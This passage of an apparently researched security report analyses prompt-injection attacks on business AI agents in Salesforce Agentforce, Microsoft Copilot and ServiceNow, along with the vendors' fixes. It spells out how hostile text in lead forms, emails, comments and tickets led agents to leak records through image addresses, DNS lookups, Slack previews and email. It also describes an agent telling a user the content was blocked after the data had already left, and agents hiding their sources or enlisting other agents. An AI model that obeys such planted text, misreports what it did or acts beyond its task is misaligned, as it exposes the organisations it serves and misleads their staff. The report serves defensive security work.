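5. The employee's browser requested the image, as browsers do for every image on a page, and this request carried the email addresses to an outside server.

The last two steps work because a web address can contain extra text after the server's name. The server receives the whole address and can record it, even if it has no picture to send back. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls the flaw a classic case of the trifecta. The technique of sending data out in a web address was already two years old. Zenity dates it to 18 June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it on a Bing agent.

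Salesforce already had a defence against it. Its web application gave the browser a content security policy, which lists the only servers from which a page may load images and other material. But the list still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had lapsed. Anyone could register that domain, and browsers would then send data to its new owner because the domain was on the list.

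To fix the vulnerability, Salesforce corrected the list and regained control of the expired domain, then applied another list, called Trusted URLs, to what its agents write. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes both measures. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that enforcement of Trusted URLs began on 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report, and quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

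Both steps of the repair concern where an agent's answer may go, as the spokesperson described. Neither changes what the model does with the Description field. For that, Noma advised Salesforce customers to validate input strictly, look for prompt injection in every field that outsiders control, and sanitize data from untrusted sources. This is hard with sales enquiries because a genuine one may also contain requests, such as "please send me your prices and tell me which plan suits a small school". A filter that removed requests would defeat the purpose of the form.

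### What a list of allowed addresses can and cannot do

Trusted URLs takes effect when the Salesforce web application displays the agent's answer. PromptArmor explains that the application removes every web address that does not count as trusted before the employee sees the answer. Several known attacks on Agentforce fail if this removes the attacker's address, because they need it to appear in the answer.

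An important advantage of such a list is that it does not depend on the model. An attacker can keep trying new wordings until the model follows one, but no wording will add a server to the list. The list also interferes little with everyday use, since an agent that answers questions about customers rarely needs to show an image from an unknown website.

But the list protects the data only if every domain on it is safe. The expired domain was presumably harmless when Salesforce added it and became dangerous when its registration lapsed, so someone has to keep checking who owns each domain. The program that enforces the list must also interpret every address exactly as the browser will. Otherwise, an address that the program treats as safe may take the browser to an attacker's server. The list also works only where the software applies it. An agent that can send email, for example, can leak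 data without putting a web address in its answer.

Even a perfect list would not stop the agent from following a stranger's text, and an agent can also do harm inside the database. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, against Salesforce's Einstein assistant. Bargury planted records that looked like ordinary customer cases and waited for a sales representative to ask a routine question about the latest ones. The attack rerouted the company's customer contacts through a domain the attacker controlled. If an attacker can get an agent to change contact details like this, the company's staff will later send the data out in their normal correspondence.

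### PipeLeak: customer records by email

Capsule published PipeLeak on 15 April 2026, seven months after ForcedLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the attack began as ForcedLeak had, with instructions in a public lead form and an employee who later asked the agent to review or process the lead. In Capsule's demonstration, the agent then retrieved customer data with a function named GetLeadsInformation and emailed it to an outside address. Capsule showed that the agent could collect and send many leads at once, not only the one the employee had asked about, so one form entry could extract records in bulk.

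Trusted URLs offered no obvious protection against this attack. PromptArmor describes the feature as a control on answers that the web application displays, but here the agent used a tool to send the data out in a message. The agent used two functions that its owner had given it, and both worked as designed.

CSO Online does not give a severity score or the date of Capsule's report to Salesforce. It says that one of Capsule's findings was "critical" but received no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. That must be PipeLeak, because Capsule's parallel finding in Microsoft's Copilot Studio did receive one. The lack of an entry is not evidence that the flaw was minor, because customers mainly use the catalogue to learn what to update, and Salesforce updates its own servers. But a security team that follows only the catalogue would not have learned of PipeLeak.

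Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but said the route by which the data left was "configuration-specific", and pointed to an optional control that requires a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. This position has considerable merit. An agent can send email only if it has an email tool, and a customer who had switched on the approval step would have seen the message before it went out. Salesforce also cannot reasonably remove email from software for salespeople.

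According to CSO Online, Capsule answered that manual approval undermines the purpose of an autonomous agent. It also said the deeper problem was insecure defaults, since a system built for automation should not let untrusted input change an agent's goals. The point about defaults seems stronger, because Salesforce chooses the standard settings and a customer who accepts them has probably not thought about prompt injection.

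Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce then "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for email actions. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* also lists the flaw as patched. The new default is slightly awkward for Capsule, which had criticized that same approval step. But Capsule had also called for strict controls on outgoing email, and confirmation is one such control.

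With confirmation switched on, an agent that has followed a stranger's text can still compose the email, which then waits for an employee's approval.

### SalesBleed: past the list and into Slack

Zenity reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June 2026, less than nine months after Trusted URLs took effect, and published it on 24 September. The fullest account is a Russian news report, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), which describes three problems: a way to bypass Trusted URLs, a leak through link previews in the workplace chat program Slack, and the agent's ability to post Slack messages without human approval. SalesBleed has no CVE, according to the Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026).

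The two reports differ slightly on whose access the agent used. Antipov writes that it could reach other records that the employee asking the question had rights to. 三村 stresses the agent's own legitimate permissions, and adds that in Zenity's test environment the component for general customer records could read the Accounts table as well as the Leads table. Either way, the outsider's lack of privileges made no difference. In Salesforce, accounts are normally companies that a business already deals with, so text from an unknown enquirer led the agent to data about established customers.

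Zenity's demonstration took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes Zenity's researchers as saying that an attacker could also have used the injected text to request anything the agent's record search could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

Zenity and the press call the attack zero-click because the victim does not have to click on a link or an attachment. In Antipov's account, however, an employee still had to ask the agent to process the lead, a routine request that would not have seemed risky. Antipov also points out that the lead stayed in the database, so every later question about it gave the injected text another chance to take effect.

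#### Domain-name lookups as an exit for data

Like ForcedLeak, the bypass of Trusted URLs used an image. According to Antipov, the program that checked addresses mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, and let through addresses it should have removed. Poireault describes the technique as exfiltration (moving data to someone who should not have it) through DNS, the domain name system.

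Before a browser can load something from a named server, it must find the server's numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory. The lookup goes roughly as follows.

1. The browser asks a nearby directory server, usually one run by the company or its internet provider.
2. If that server does not know the answer, it finds out which directory server is responsible for the domain and passes the question on. The owner of the domain controls that server.
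3. The owner's server replies with the numerical address, and only then can the browser connect to the website and request a page or an image.

The owner of a domain such as "example.com" can add text in front of its name, as in "mail.example.com". A lookup for the longer name still goes to the owner's directory server. If an agent writes customer data into the added text, the owner can read the data in a log of lookups, even if the browser never requests an image. A full name can have only about 250 characters, so one lookup carries little data, but a company name and deal size fit easily.

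This route is hard to block from outside the agent. Blocking the connection to the website is too late if the lookup has already happened, and a company cannot simply forbid lookups, because almost everything on its network depends on them. The safest place to stop the data is in the agent's answer, before any program tries to use the address. Trusted URLs was supposed to do that, so a mistake in how it parsed addresses had serious consequences.

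Antipov describes the browser's request for an image, while Poireault describes lookups. The two accounts are compatible because a browser has to look up a server's name before it can load an image from that server.

Antipov also reports that after the request containing the data had gone out, the agent could still tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content. An employee who saw that notice would have had good reason to think the defence had worked, and so no reason to report a leak. Antipov compares this with a flaw found the same month in a product called Kiro, where data could leave before the user gave permission by pressing a button.

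#### Previews and posts in Slack

Many companies connect their agents to Slack. When a message contains a link, Slack automatically fetches the linked page to show a preview. If an agent posts a link with customer data in its address, Slack sends that data to the server named in the link. The content security policy in Salesforce's web application cannot stop this because the request doesn't come from the employee's browser.

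This way of leaking data was public knowledge well before Zenity's report. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 2 July 2025, describes the same leak in a discontinued Anthropic program that connected AI agents to Slack, and gives it a severity score of 9.3. Salesforce learned of the problem in its own product eleven months later.

The remaining flaw involved Agentforce's standard action for replying to a Slack thread. Antipov reports that the agent could use this action without the employee's confirmation, and that the resulting message did not clearly show who had prompted it. An outsider with no Slack account could therefore plant a lead that made the agent post phishing messages in a company's internal discussions, under the agent's name. Staff who are wary of email from strangers may be much less wary of a reply from their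 company's own agent in a thread they already follow.

Salesforce repaired these problems one at a time. Poireault reports that it fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, and Antipov and 三村 say the fix was confirmed on 19 August. On 20 August, Zenity confirmed that messages in Slack now showed who was behind them. By 21 September, Zenity had confirmed that sensitive Slack actions required the user's approval by default and that the whole attack no longer worked. Zenity published its findings on 24 September. According to these dates, Salesforce finished its repairs before the details became public. Neither Poireault nor Antipov quotes a statement from the company.

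The name on a Slack message helps colleagues trace a strange post. But it is presumably the name of the employee whose question triggered the agent, since the agent cannot reliably detect that the message originated in a lead. The approval step offers more protection because that employee can now stop the message.

### Closed exits and an open entrance

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
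| Finder | Noma Security | Capsule Security | Zenity Labs |
| Reported to Salesforce | 28 July 2025 | No date in CSO Online | 1 June 2026 |
| Published | September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Severity score (CVSS) | 9.1, later 9.4 | None in CSO Online | None in Poireault or Antipov |
| Data taken in the demonstration | Email addresses of leads | Lead records in bulk | Company names, deal sizes, email addresses |
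| Way out | Address of an image | Email | Address of an image, domain-name lookup, Slack preview |
| Repair | Corrected list of allowed servers; Trusted URLs | Confirmation by a person before the agent sends email | Corrected check in Trusted URLs; named sender and confirmation in Slack |

Most of these repairs restrict where data can go. Confirmation leaves the route open but requires a person to approve its use. None of the documented changes affects how the model treats the text in the field, though Salesforce's statement that it remediated the specific PipeLeak scenario could refer to a change it has not described.

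The order of events also suggests that Salesforce had not found a way to make the model disregard instructions in a lead. After Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs in September 2025, text in a lead form still directed the agent in Capsule's demonstration and again in Zenity's. Salesforce may still have made injection harder, but the press accounts don't include how many attempts the attacks took.

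Salesforce's approach is defensible, because blocking the routes by which data can leave removes one part of the trifecta. 三村 fairly describes Trusted URLs as one layer among several that does not prevent prompt injection itself. But an agent usually has more of these routes than its designers have listed, and each new connection to another program, such as Slack, can add one. In a single year, researchers got data out of Agentforce through images, email, domain-name lookups and link previews, and at least two of those routes were already public at the time.

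Confirmation and lists of allowed addresses also prevent different kinds of leaks, so a company needs both. A confirmation step for email applies to every message the agent tries to send, whatever address or wording the attacker has chosen. But it doesn't affect an image in an answer, because the agent displays images without calling a tool, which leaves the software no action to hold for confirmation. A list of allowed addresses can block the image without stopping the email.

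The repairs also did not reduce the range of records the agent could read, as far as public reports show. An agent needs only one lead to summarize one enquiry, but in these demonstrations it could read many leads, and in Zenity's it could also read account records. Poireault reports Zenity's warning that the same pattern, in effect the trifecta, is not unique to Agentforce.

### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

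No company is publicly known to have lost data through ForcedLeak, PipeLeak or SalesBleed. 三村 reports no confirmed real-world abuse in the public documents on SalesBleed. Only the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes PipeLeak and the parallel Microsoft flaw as exploited in practice. Its summary is labelled as AI-generated and names Capsule as the discoverer. The entry most likely misreports Capsule's demonstrations as real thefts.

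Criminals want this kind of data and have other ways to get it. In June 2026, intruders took Salesforce data from customers of Klue, a market-intelligence service that connects to its customers' sales databases. The victims included the security companies Huntress and Tanium (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). The intruders used Klue's connections to those databases and did not need to manipulate a language model. While such routes remain open, attackers have less reason to try prompt injection, which depends on how a model responds.

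Data theft through a lead form could also have gone unnoticed, because the agent's searches would have looked like an employee's ordinary work and the data could have left in a request for an image. But a company that used Agentforce before the repairs can search its table of leads for the injected text, which would still be there unless somebody has deleted it.

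## Microsoft's Copilots: a SharePoint form and an incoming email

On 15 April 2026, the same day it published PipeLeak, Capsule Security published a flaw in Microsoft's software that it named ShareLeak. The attack started in the comment field of a form and didn't require an employee to ask about the entry. In both respects, it resembles an attack through a school's web form with an automated reader more closely than the Salesforce attacks do.

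Microsoft calls several products Copilot. Copilot Studio, much like Agentforce, is a platform where organizations build their own agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a ready-made assistant that answers an employee's questions from their email, files and chats. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio. EchoLeak, an older and much better documented flaw, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### ShareLeak: from a comment field to the customer lists

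SharePoint is Microsoft's software for internal websites. Organizations also use it to keep tables of data, called lists, and to collect entries through forms. In Capsule's demonstration, a Copilot Studio agent processed entries from a form with a public comment field. The agent could read other SharePoint lists, which contained customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and it could send email through Outlook. It therefore had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

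The fullest account of the attack is a VentureBeat article, copied in diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions, and nothing between the form and the model checked the text. The injected comment imitated a system message, which developers use to set an agent's task. The agent then searched the customer lists and emailed what it found to an outside address.

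At the fictional school, the software labeled the parents' notes as tool output. Ye and colleagues showed that models give such labels less weight than developers intend, but the comment in ShareLeak apparently lacked even that weak protection.

Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-21520 in the public catalogue of flaws, rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. According to the entry, an attacker needed no privileges, and no user had to do anything. This was because submitting the form started the agent, and VentureBeat advises companies to check agents "triggered by SharePoint forms". In the Salesforce attacks, an employee had to ask about the lead first and might have wondered about a strange answer.

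The entry also rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on data integrity as none. This fits what Capsule demonstrated, but an organization whose agent could also edit lists or close cases would have risked more damage. Microsoft classifies the flaw as command injection, the general category for input that a program mistakes for part of a command. David C's warning applies to that label, because developers who know the category may expect a complete fix.

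Email was a known way to get data out of a Copilot Studio agent more than four months before Capsule found ShareLeak. In July 2025, Zenity built a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with the platform, and emailed it injected text. The agent replied with customer data, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). The article expresses distrust of security companies' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls this one sobering.

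CSO Online reports that Microsoft fixed ShareLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Neither the catalogue entry nor the press coverage describes the fix, so customers cannot tell whether Microsoft now keeps comments separate from the agent's instructions, restricts what the agent can email, or does both.

Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to assign a CVE to a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. A CVE is useful even when customers have nothing to install, because they learn from it that they should look back through their records.

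### Whether the data left before or after the repair

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December, fixed it on 15 January 2026 and published the catalogue entry on 22 January. Capsule released the details on 15 April.

During Capsule's testing, one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the agent's request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. The press accounts do not identify the mechanism or explain why the flag did not stop the email. A flag prevents a leak only if the software holds the action until a person or another program approves or rejects it. A second safeguard, data loss prevention software, checks outgoing traffic for confidential material. It did not trigger because the agent used a legitimate Outlook function, which the system treated as authorized.

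Some readers took this to mean that the patch had failed. Claw Times headlined its report "The Patch That Didn't Hold" and wrote that Microsoft's patch, which it dated a month too early, did not fully prevent the leak. VentureBeat's headline can be read the same way. If that reading were correct, a stranger could still have used a comment field to steal a customer list in April.

But the test almost certainly took place before the repair, although neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online dates it. VentureBeat tells customers to search for signs of theft between 24 November and 15 January, and that end date makes sense only if the repair worked. It also says that PipeLeak got past Salesforce's earlier repair of ForcedLeak, but doesn't say this about ShareLeak and Microsoft's repair. CSO Online, which had Capsule's findings before publication, describes the flag as part of the original attack and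 says Microsoft patched the issue after disclosure. The "anyway" in VentureBeat's headline fits the flag, which the agent's email got past, better than the patch.

The recommended search period starts too late, however, because the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it on 24 November. An organization that wants to know whether anyone exploited it should search from the day it first connected an agent to a form.

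### EchoLeak: an email that nobody opened

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) became public on 11 June 2025, ten months before ShareLeak. It was found by the research department of Aim Security, which is now Cato AI Labs, part of the network company Cato Networks. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the head of Cato AI Labs, describes the attack in detail. Its severity score was 9.3, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

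Only an organization's own employees can use its Microsoft 365 Copilot, but anyone can email those employees, and such an email could enter the assistant's prompt.

1. The email arrives in an employee's mailbox and stays there unread.
2. The employee asks Copilot a question about something else, such as a company procedure.
3. Copilot searches everything the employee can open, including the mailbox, stored files, SharePoint sites and chats, for passages related to the question.
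4. Copilot adds the passages it finds to the prompt. If a passage from the email is among them, the model reads it next to the company's internal documents.

The search covers the whole mailbox, including emails the employee hasn't opened, and retrieves an email if it looks relevant to the question. Search systems of this kind commonly convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The system then retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so Ravia could only assume that it works similarly.

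A short email on one subject would match only a few questions, so Aim's researchers sent a long one with sections on many everyday office subjects. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often this worked. The attack shows that whoever writes a stored text has some control over when an assistant reads it. Someone who submits a sales lead has to wait until an employee asks about that lead, but this email could be retrieved for questions that had nothing to do with its sender.

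Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organization directs the model to information inside it. He draws a parallel with older software that is in effect Hardy's confused deputy. He thinks a defence should look for this violation, because the wording of such an email need not look suspicious.

### Four protections and why they failed

Microsoft had not left Copilot undefended. The email had to get past four protections, and each failed for a different reason.

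| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep emails with injected instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete outside addresses from Copilot's answers | The filter recognized only some of the ways to write a link or an image |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown servers | The list of allowed servers included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request |
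| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer drew on | The email asked its reader not to mention it, and the model complied |

The classifier's task was hard because ordinary business email is full of requests. Ravia considers malicious emails difficult but not impossible to detect, and attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of realistic training examples.

Link removal failed in much the same way as Salesforce's Trusted URLs did a year later. In both cases, the program that checked the answer and the program that displayed it interpreted the same text differently. At first the researchers could only get a link through, which the employee would have had to click. They then had the model write an image instead, which loads without a click.

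The content security policy blocked that image, so the researchers searched Microsoft's list of allowed servers for one that would pass the request on. They first found a SharePoint function, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service had no such condition. When the employee's browser requested the image from it, the service requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. ForcedLeak worked because a domain on Salesforce's list had lapsed, but the allowed domains used here still belonged to Microsoft, and the Teams service was working normally. Whoever maintains a list of allowed servers therefore has to check what each server will fetch for other people, as well as who owns it.

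The missing reference made the leak harder to notice, though it did not help the data leave. Reddy and Gujral (2025) observe in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on the published material, that the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

The model did not have to call any tool to send the data, so, as with images in Agentforce, the software had no action to hold for confirmation. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, and the attack took its data from what was already in the model's context, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved. This limited the damage, because one answer could leak only what was in the context at that moment. In Capsule's demonstrations, by contrast, the agents went on to search for more data.

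Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI product, though the victim still had to ask the assistant a question, as with SalesBleed. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks that people had already found in a dozen products, and as another case of the lethal trifecta. Both accounts are fair, because the route for extracting data was familiar, but earlier attacks had usually required the user to point the assistant at the hostile text or had limited what the attacker could take.

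### What Microsoft changed, and ReLeak

Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft completed its repair in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft again made the repair on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. Aim knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before the repair.

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kinds of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly introduced options that keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in certain situations. These options go further than any documented repair to Agentforce, because a model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives. But answering a question about a supplier may require the supplier's emails. Without them, Copilot would give a worse answer,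 and employees might well switch the restriction off.

The case study also charts eight possible defences against EchoLeak. According to the chart, four would stop the automatic leak: a list of allowed addresses, a strict content security policy, a controlled server for images, and a person who approves the use of outside content. The other four, including a rule that Copilot answers from internal sources by default, would not. But elsewhere Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement is more convincing, because the attack needs the email to be in the prompt. They also mention "our tests" when they explain the chart, but they ran no experiments and the caption calls it theoretical, so it is best read as a set of informed guesses.

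On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. In all three, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the email sits unopened in the inbox until the employee makes a legitimate request that causes Copilot to retrieve it. The data then leaves through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code. A documented block on outgoing traffic from a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which a program runs, failed.

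Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the finders concluded "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the facts partly support it. More than a year after EchoLeak became public, an outsider's unread email could still direct Copilot despite Microsoft's defences against prompt injection. As with Agentforce, new routes out were found after the vendor closed the old ones.

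### Copilot flaws that began with a link

The security company Varonis published three other Copilot flaws in 2026, and press reports often mention them together with EchoLeak. In all three, the victim had to open a specially made web address that carried text to Copilot, which processed it much as if the victim had typed it. The attacker did not have to place anything in a mailbox or a record beforehand.

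Reprompt, which became public in January, affected the consumer version of Copilot. One click on a link started a conversation in which the attacker's server supplied all further commands. Copilot's answers, with details such as the victim's name, location and past chats, went back to the attacker. The attack continued even after the victim closed the chat, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Reprompt also differed from EchoLeak in that the victim did not have to ask Copilot anything, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which republished Varonis's description.

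SearchLeak, published on 15 June, used a link to the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, so the text came in through the search box instead of an email. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists login codes, emails, meeting details and private files among the data the attack could reach. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), the chain ended with Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, fetching an image, so the data left much as it had in EchoLeak.

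CoSnitch, reported in August, also began with a malicious link and ended with Copilot leaking sensitive data, but it added text to Copilot's lasting memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a similar use of memory, in which injected text took effect again after a restart.

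An institution can learn less about its forms from these flaws than from ShareLeak and EchoLeak. Labeling outside text as untrusted would not have helped, because the text arrived in the place reserved for the user's own words. It is doubtful that this counts as indirect prompt injection under the definition based on authority, since the software never presented the text to the model as data. Measures against phishing also offer some protection, because an employee can decline to click on a link but cannot decline to receive a form entry.

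SearchLeak can be both "critical" and medium in severity, because Microsoft publishes a rating on its own scale next to the CVSS score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) contrasts Varonis's rating of "critical" with Microsoft's score of 6.5, which is medium. But Varonis's text, as the Cloud Security Alliance republished it, attributes the "critical" rating to Microsoft as well. ShareLeak is also "critical" on Microsoft's scale, with a CVSS score of 7.5, according to STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

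### How the OECD's monitor classed the April findings

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of events involving AI. It classifies an event as an incident if an AI system has led to harm, and as a hazard if one plausibly could. The distinction matters because policymakers and researchers may use such a database to count how often AI causes harm.

The monitor's entry on ShareLeak and PipeLeak classes them as an incident on the grounds that the vulnerabilities "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)". It also says that data leaked "despite patches and safety mechanisms", and it counts the result as direct harm to property and to the security of organizations. The OECD labels this reasoning as AI-generated and not its official view.

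No public evidence shows that attackers used these flaws to steal data from a company. CSO Online reports that Capsule's researchers extracted the data, and VentureBeat describes a proof of concept. CISO Whisperer's summary says only that the flaws "could have allowed" outsiders to leak data. Nobody has named a company that lost any. STAR Labs' copy of Microsoft's advisory lists ShareLeak as "Not Exploited", and the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in the note it added to the catalogue entry on 24 January 2026.

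The phrase about patches probably comes from the same misreading of the test that Claw Times made. The claim of practical exploitation is true in a narrow sense, because Capsule did run the attack on Microsoft's and Salesforce's actual products and extract data. But on the published evidence, ShareLeak and PipeLeak were hazards rather than incidents, because a researcher who takes data from a test installation harms nobody. If such tests counted as incidents, every successful security test of an AI product would be one, and the monitor's count would rise fastest in the years when researchers did the most testing.

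Security reporting regularly describes tests in the language of crime, which makes it more understandable when an automated classifier mistakes a test for a real attack. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although Cato's researchers built the attacks and Cato knows of no use by anyone else. Ars Technica attributes Reprompt to "hackers" and explains in the next sentence that they worked for Varonis. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit that someone had "weaponized", but also report that Microsoft had no evidence of its use outside the research.

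The official statements have limits too. CISA made its assessment almost three months before Capsule published the details, so it does not cover anything that came to light later. Microsoft runs the service and can search its own logs, so its statement is the best evidence available. But an email that an agent sends through a legitimate Outlook function looks much like any other, and Microsoft has not said how it checked.

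## Support tickets read with an administrator's access: ServiceNow, Supabase and Atlassian

In the Salesforce and Microsoft attacks, the stolen data had to reach an outside server or mailbox, so the vendors could respond by restricting images, links and emails. A support ticket gives an attacker a simpler way to collect data, because the person who submits a ticket can normally read the replies to it. If an agent copies confidential data into the ticket, the attacker can read it there without the agent sending anything outside the institution's own software.

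Researchers demonstrated this attack in 2025 on ServiceNow, which large organizations use for their internal help desks, and on a customer support desk built on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for software developers. A 2026 finding about Atlassian, which makes the ticket system Jira, involved a web address instead. ServiceNow and Supabase did not deny that the attacks worked. The argument was about how much blame belonged to the product and how much to the customer who had set it up.

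### How one ServiceNow agent enlisted another

ServiceNow's AI features, called Now Assist, include ready-made agents with narrow jobs. In November 2025, AppOmni, a company that sells security software for business applications, showed that text in a ticket could lead a fairly harmless agent to pass work to a more powerful one. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, had found the problem earlier that year.

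Costello put two of ServiceNow's standard agents on a chat channel that only an administrator could use. The categorizing agent reads help-desk tickets and summarizes them. The record agent can read, create and change records in a large group of tables, including the one that holds the tickets. He also created an ordinary user account that could submit tickets but not read anyone else's.

1. From the ordinary account, Costello submitted a ticket with injected text in its description field. The text referred to another ticket, which that account could not open.
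2. The administrator gave the categorizing agent a routine task that involved the new ticket.
3. The agent read the description and treated the injected text as part of its task. The task now included changing a record, which was not this agent's job.
4. ServiceNow's software searched for an agent that could do it, found the record agent and handed over the work.
5. The record agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the description of the new one.
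6. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the copy.

Step 4 relies on a feature called agent discovery. One background program manages the work and assigns tasks, and another looks for the most suitable agent for each task. This is useful when an employee's request needs several skills, because nobody has to plan the sequence in advance. Costello writes that most users, and even the platform's administrators, don't know these two programs exist.

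The attack, which AppOmni calls "second-order prompt injection", is indirect prompt injection with an extra stage. A reviewer who assessed only the categorizing agent would see that it reads tickets and writes summaries, and might reasonably conclude that a hostile ticket could at worst produce a misleading summary. That would be true of an assistant that works alone, as the one that summarizes discussions in Canvas apparently does. With agent discovery, the possible damage depends on every agent that the first one can reach.

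In other tests, Costello used more complex text to make an agent assign roles, including administrator, to the attacker's account. This is worse than stealing a ticket, because the attacker can then log in and use the new privileges without having to influence a model again. On a system that could send email, he also got agents to email out the contents of records.

These were all tests. Costello set up the agents and the ordinary account himself, and AppOmni does not report an attack on any customer. The AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as "risk research, not an incident report". The OECD's monitor failed to make that distinction for ShareLeak and PipeLeak.

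### Why the agents had the reader's privileges

Both agents worked with the administrator's privileges because the administrator had started the conversation. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes this as the standard setting. The alternative is to give the agent a separate account with its own fixed roles, which ServiceNow recommends only if the agent needs more access than its user.

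The standard setting, which gives the agent only the privileges of the person asking, is a sensible protection against a different kind of misuse. If the agent always had access to every ticket, it would be a confused deputy, and any employee could read confidential tickets by asking the agent about them.

But this check applies only to the account making the request, which was not the ticket author's. ServiceNow's access rules correctly blocked the ordinary account from opening the confidential ticket directly. The rules also correctly allowed the administrator's agent to open it, yet the attacker still got the contents.

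If ServiceNow had followed the rule of thumb that David C passed on, it would have limited the agents to the privileges of the ticket's author. That is more practical here than with a week of absence notes, since an agent that categorizes one ticket hardly needs to read any others. But the rule becomes unworkable again when the administrator asks an agent to compare fifty tickets.

ServiceNow offers a simpler restriction called role masking, which limits the roles an agent may use when it runs under the account of the person asking. An administrator's categorizing agent could then work without the administrator role. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* presents role masking as a way to enforce least privilege, giving a program only the access its job requires. Role masking would have stopped the demonstration if the remaining roles could not open the confidential ticket. It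 does not apply to agents with their own fixed accounts, which are the ones likely to have unusually broad access.

### The protection that was on, and the settings that mattered more

ServiceNow's built-in protection against prompt injection was on throughout Costello's tests. AppOmni does not explain why it failed to stop the attack. It may have failed because the injected text asked the agent to read and update tickets, which is routine help-desk work. These steps were harmful only in combination, because the agent moved the contents of a ticket the requester could not open into one the requester could open.

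Costello concludes that an agent's configuration is as important as the protections in its prompt, and sometimes more effective. The same article recommends an agent-monitoring product that AppOmni sells, but most of its other advice concerns settings that customers already have.

| Setting | Standard value | Effect | AppOmni's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Either of two models, both of which support agent discovery | Allows agents to find one another | With such a model, divide the agents into teams |
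| Team | All agents on the same channel | Determines which agents can work together | One team for each task, with no unnecessary agents |
| Discoverable | On when an agent is published | Makes the agent available to its team | No separate advice |
| Execution mode of a tool | None named by AppOmni | A supervised tool waits for the user's approval, and an autonomous one does not | Supervised for tools that read or change records or send email |
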